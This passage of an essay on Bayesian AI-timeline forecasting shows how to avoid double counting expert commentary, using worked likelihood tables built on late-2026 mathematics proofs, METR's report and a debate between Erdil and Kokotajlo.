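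Xinhua reports that Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in a single quarter. That counts against slow progress, but the forecaster thinks buyers would order as many chips in the middle scenario as in the fast one, so the growth doesn't help separate those two. The jobs gap has ratios close to 1 because causes other than AI could explain much of it.

### Three commentators who cite the same proofs

The month's evidence also includes three people who say the mathematics results have convinced them that progress will be fast. One is Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay of 13 November calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". The other two, a software founder and an economist, are invented. Taken at face value, each statement has likelihoods of 1 : 2 : 4.

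| Treatment of the three statements | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.1% | 9.7% | 90.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.8% | 23.1% | 76.1% |
| Counted as repeats | 4.6% | 44.0% | 51.4% |

If the commentators know nothing about the question beyond the proofs, the last row is right, because they would have written the same things in any scenario in which those proofs appeared. Full weight then effectively counts the proofs four times, once as data and three times as commentary, and makes the forecast for fast progress 39 percentage points too high. A factor of one half still counts them two and a half times and makes the forecast 25 points too high.

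The remaining error also grows with the number of commentators. If ten people cited the proofs, a factor of one half would put the probability of fast progress at 97%. Counting all ten as one statement at full weight would reduce the error, but the probability would still be 69%, because even one statement repeats evidence that the forecaster has already counted.

Only a λ of zero would remove the whole double count, and it would also silence anyone who had something new to say.

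The same problem arises when the repeated evidence is older. A forecaster who counted the Navier–Stokes result in September would already have it in their prior. Patel's essay came a week before the Riemann proof, so it could not have been a reaction to that proof, but it would still repeat evidence the forecaster had counted.

### What Patel's change of mind adds

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it possible as early as 2027. This forecast is more informative than the same one from a lifelong enthusiast, because Patel had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job was holding back its usefulness (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

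But the forecaster has to ask how likely this sceptic was to change sides *given the proofs*. Suppose the chance was 40% in the slow scenario, 50% in the middle one and 60% in the fast one, since a sceptic might also have noticed other signs of fast progress. The likelihoods are then in the ratio 1 : 1.25 : 1.5, which already allows for the repetition, and the forecast for fast progress rises from 51% to 56%.

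Besides METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, the essay contains two measurements that have nothing to do with mathematics:

- At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

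It is better to enter all three as separate data than to use Patel's opinion in their place. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in their own figures, and OpenAI's figure measures use, not productivity. If the forecaster gave METR's finding likelihoods of 1 : 1.5 : 3, the data alone would put fast progress at 69%. The forecaster would then have a good reason for a high number, and would need to count the finding only once, however many people wrote about it.

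Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed on 9 November that METR's report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Lifland and colleagues named the report as the biggest influence on their new forecast, and Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for help with the essay.

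None of these writers could check most of what METR saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Agreement among people who have read the public version therefore does little to confirm METR's conclusions.

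#### Does mathematics say much about AI research?

Patel's most important contribution may be the argument that the skills behind the proofs will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Current AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematicians also want new concepts and good questions, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can supply those. But AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

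One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He and a Princeton student had also studied models' initial training on large amounts of text, and found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, tasks that might also suit AI.

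In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin read an earlier mathematical result very differently. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. Wiblin was impressed but barely changed his forecast, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics. He was more interested in messy work, such as running a café. An AI managing one in Stockholm had hired two baristas but also ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook.

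On Wiblin's reasoning, striking proofs were likely in every scenario, so their likelihoods should be close to 1 : 1 : 1. The data alone would then give fast progress a probability of 33% instead of 51%. Wiblin might not have said the same about the autumn's proofs, which were much more impressive than the one in May. Still, choosing one reading over the other changes the forecast by 19 points.

A forecaster who chose 1 : 2 : 4 *because* Patel's argument was convincing has already counted that argument. Adding the essay as commentary, even at half weight, would be another double count.

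### Adding a dissenter

On 27 November, Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The participants agreed that this was not a huge difference, but Kokotajlo's odds are more than four times Erdil's.

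They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to make this likely. That objection is about what happens after AI becomes good at research, so the proofs do little to answer it.

Suppose Erdil's statement has likelihoods of 2 : 2 : 1, which count equally for the slow and middle scenarios and against the fast one:

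| Treatment | Slow | Middle | Fast | Fast before Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at full weight | 0.2% | 17.6% | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| All four at λ = 0.5 | 1.1% | 29.7% | 69.2% | 76.1% |
| Repeats removed, Erdil at full weight | 6.2% | 59.3% | 34.6% | 51.4% |
| Repeats removed, Erdil at λ = 0.5 | 5.4% | 51.8% | 42.8% | 51.4% |

At full weight, Erdil's dissent always halves the odds of fast progress. This lowers the forecast by only 8 points when three opposing repeats are counted, but by 17 points when they are removed. Double counting therefore also makes it harder for a dissenter to change the forecast.

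The last two rows could be unfair in the other direction if we dismissed every enthusiast's statement as a repeat but accepted a sceptic's at face value. Erdil has held a similar position for some time, so restating it adds little. Giving Erdil a lower λ than the enthusiasts would also need a reason, and the AI Digest survey doesn't supply one, since people with long and short timelines did about equally well. Epoch AI cites Erdil and Eli Lifland as forecasters who disagree about what benchmark progress means for AGI.

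Erdil's statement may not favour slower progress. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave an interview that Metacast lists as *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. If his forecast has moved from about 2055 to 2040, the change is towards earlier AI. A forecaster who gave this change likelihoods of 1 : 1 : 1.2 would raise the probability of fast progress from 51% to 56%.

Likelihoods of 2 : 2 : 1 make sense only if Erdil would probably have moved further in a fast scenario. If research were going to be automated within two years, a forecaster might be half as likely to still say 2040 after an autumn like this one. The two dates may also not be comparable, since "AGI" and "full automation" don't always mean the same thing. The forecaster should choose which comparison to make before seeing which one gives the answer they prefer.

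### Signs that the factor is wrong

#### Experts keep predicting the next data release

If experts repeatedly predict results that the data-only forecast misses, λ is too low. To check this, the forecaster writes down two probabilities before each release, one with the experts' opinions and one without, and compares both with the result. Suppose the data-only forecast gives each of 20 benchmark results a 50% chance of beating a certain score, and the experts say all of them will. If 15 do, the experts probably knew something that the data-only forecast missed, since 15 or more would beat the score by chance only about 2% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if the results came from the same few models, because they wouldn't be independent.

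A week after Patel's essay, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The result fits Patel's prediction, but this single agreement means little. METR's earlier report already pointed the same way, so a forecaster who used only data would have expected it too.

Other November statements will be easier to test. Nvidia projected revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, which would be 12% growth. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and use robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right about both, it would be wrong to treat the 2040 date as the opinion of someone who underestimates AI in general.

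A forecast can also be too low for reasons other than λ. For example, when METR's report differed from what the AI Futures Project's model predicted, the group looked for faults in the model. If a data-only forecast keeps missing in the same direction even when experts have said nothing, the trend or its likelihoods need correcting, and a higher λ would only hide the error.

#### The forecast swings and swings back

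When a forecast jumps after a wave of commentary and later returns to where it was, λ is probably too high. Opinion about AGI moved this way in 2025 and 2026. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the Metaculus forecast moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Shorter timelines then became fashionable again. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* found that every prominent forecaster it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

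Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising fairly steadily. According to Wiblin, it began rising faster in September 2024 and was still on that trend in July 2026. A forecaster who followed the index would have had less reason to revise their forecast back and forth than one who followed the mood.

Mood doesn't explain all of the swing, though. Useful coding agents arrived in late 2025 and surprised many people. Part of the earlier pessimism rested on a technical argument that AI was improving largely because companies let it think for longer, which would soon become too expensive. Wiblin found this argument persuasive in January but had largely withdrawn it by July, after an analysis found that AI's costs had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human workers on the same tasks. A lower λ for bare forecasts would not have prevented that mistake, because people had misinterpreted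 the data.

The forecaster can separate these causes by recording why each change happened. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives four reasons why Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three were a new version of METR's measurements, results for new models and a faster estimated doubling time. The fourth was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, had cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. The first three are data or estimates from data, and the fourth is a judgement. With a list like this, the forecaster can rerun the forecast without the changes that came from commentary and see whether it still swings.

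FutureSearch adds that good forecasters should not be able to predict which direction they will update in. Strictly, this applies only to the average change. A forecaster at 50% might have a 90% chance of moving up to 54% and a 10% chance of dropping to 14%, which average out to 50%. But a forecaster who expects to be at 60% on average next month should already be at 60%.

This gives a way to measure excessive swings. The uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in a forecast should on average add up to the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 75%, down to 45%, up to 75% and back to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.305, more than the 0.25 expected from learning the answer for certain, yet the forecaster is as uncertain as at the start. That can happen once by chance.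 If it happens across many questions, and mostly disappears when λ is zero, the forecaster is overreacting to experts.

#### The answer depends on λ

The forecaster should also calculate the result with λ at 0.3 and 0.7. If the difference would alter a decision, it is better to publish both ends of the range than a single number. For example, a range of 63% to 75% matters to a company that would start preparing at a 70% chance of fast progress.

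That range includes all four commentators in the example. Removing the three repeats leaves only Erdil, and a λ of 0.3 then gives 46%, while 0.7 gives 39%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the first would be misleading even if the forecaster labelled it clearly. Varying λ shows how much the answer depends on the discount, but not whether the forecaster has counted the same proofs several times.
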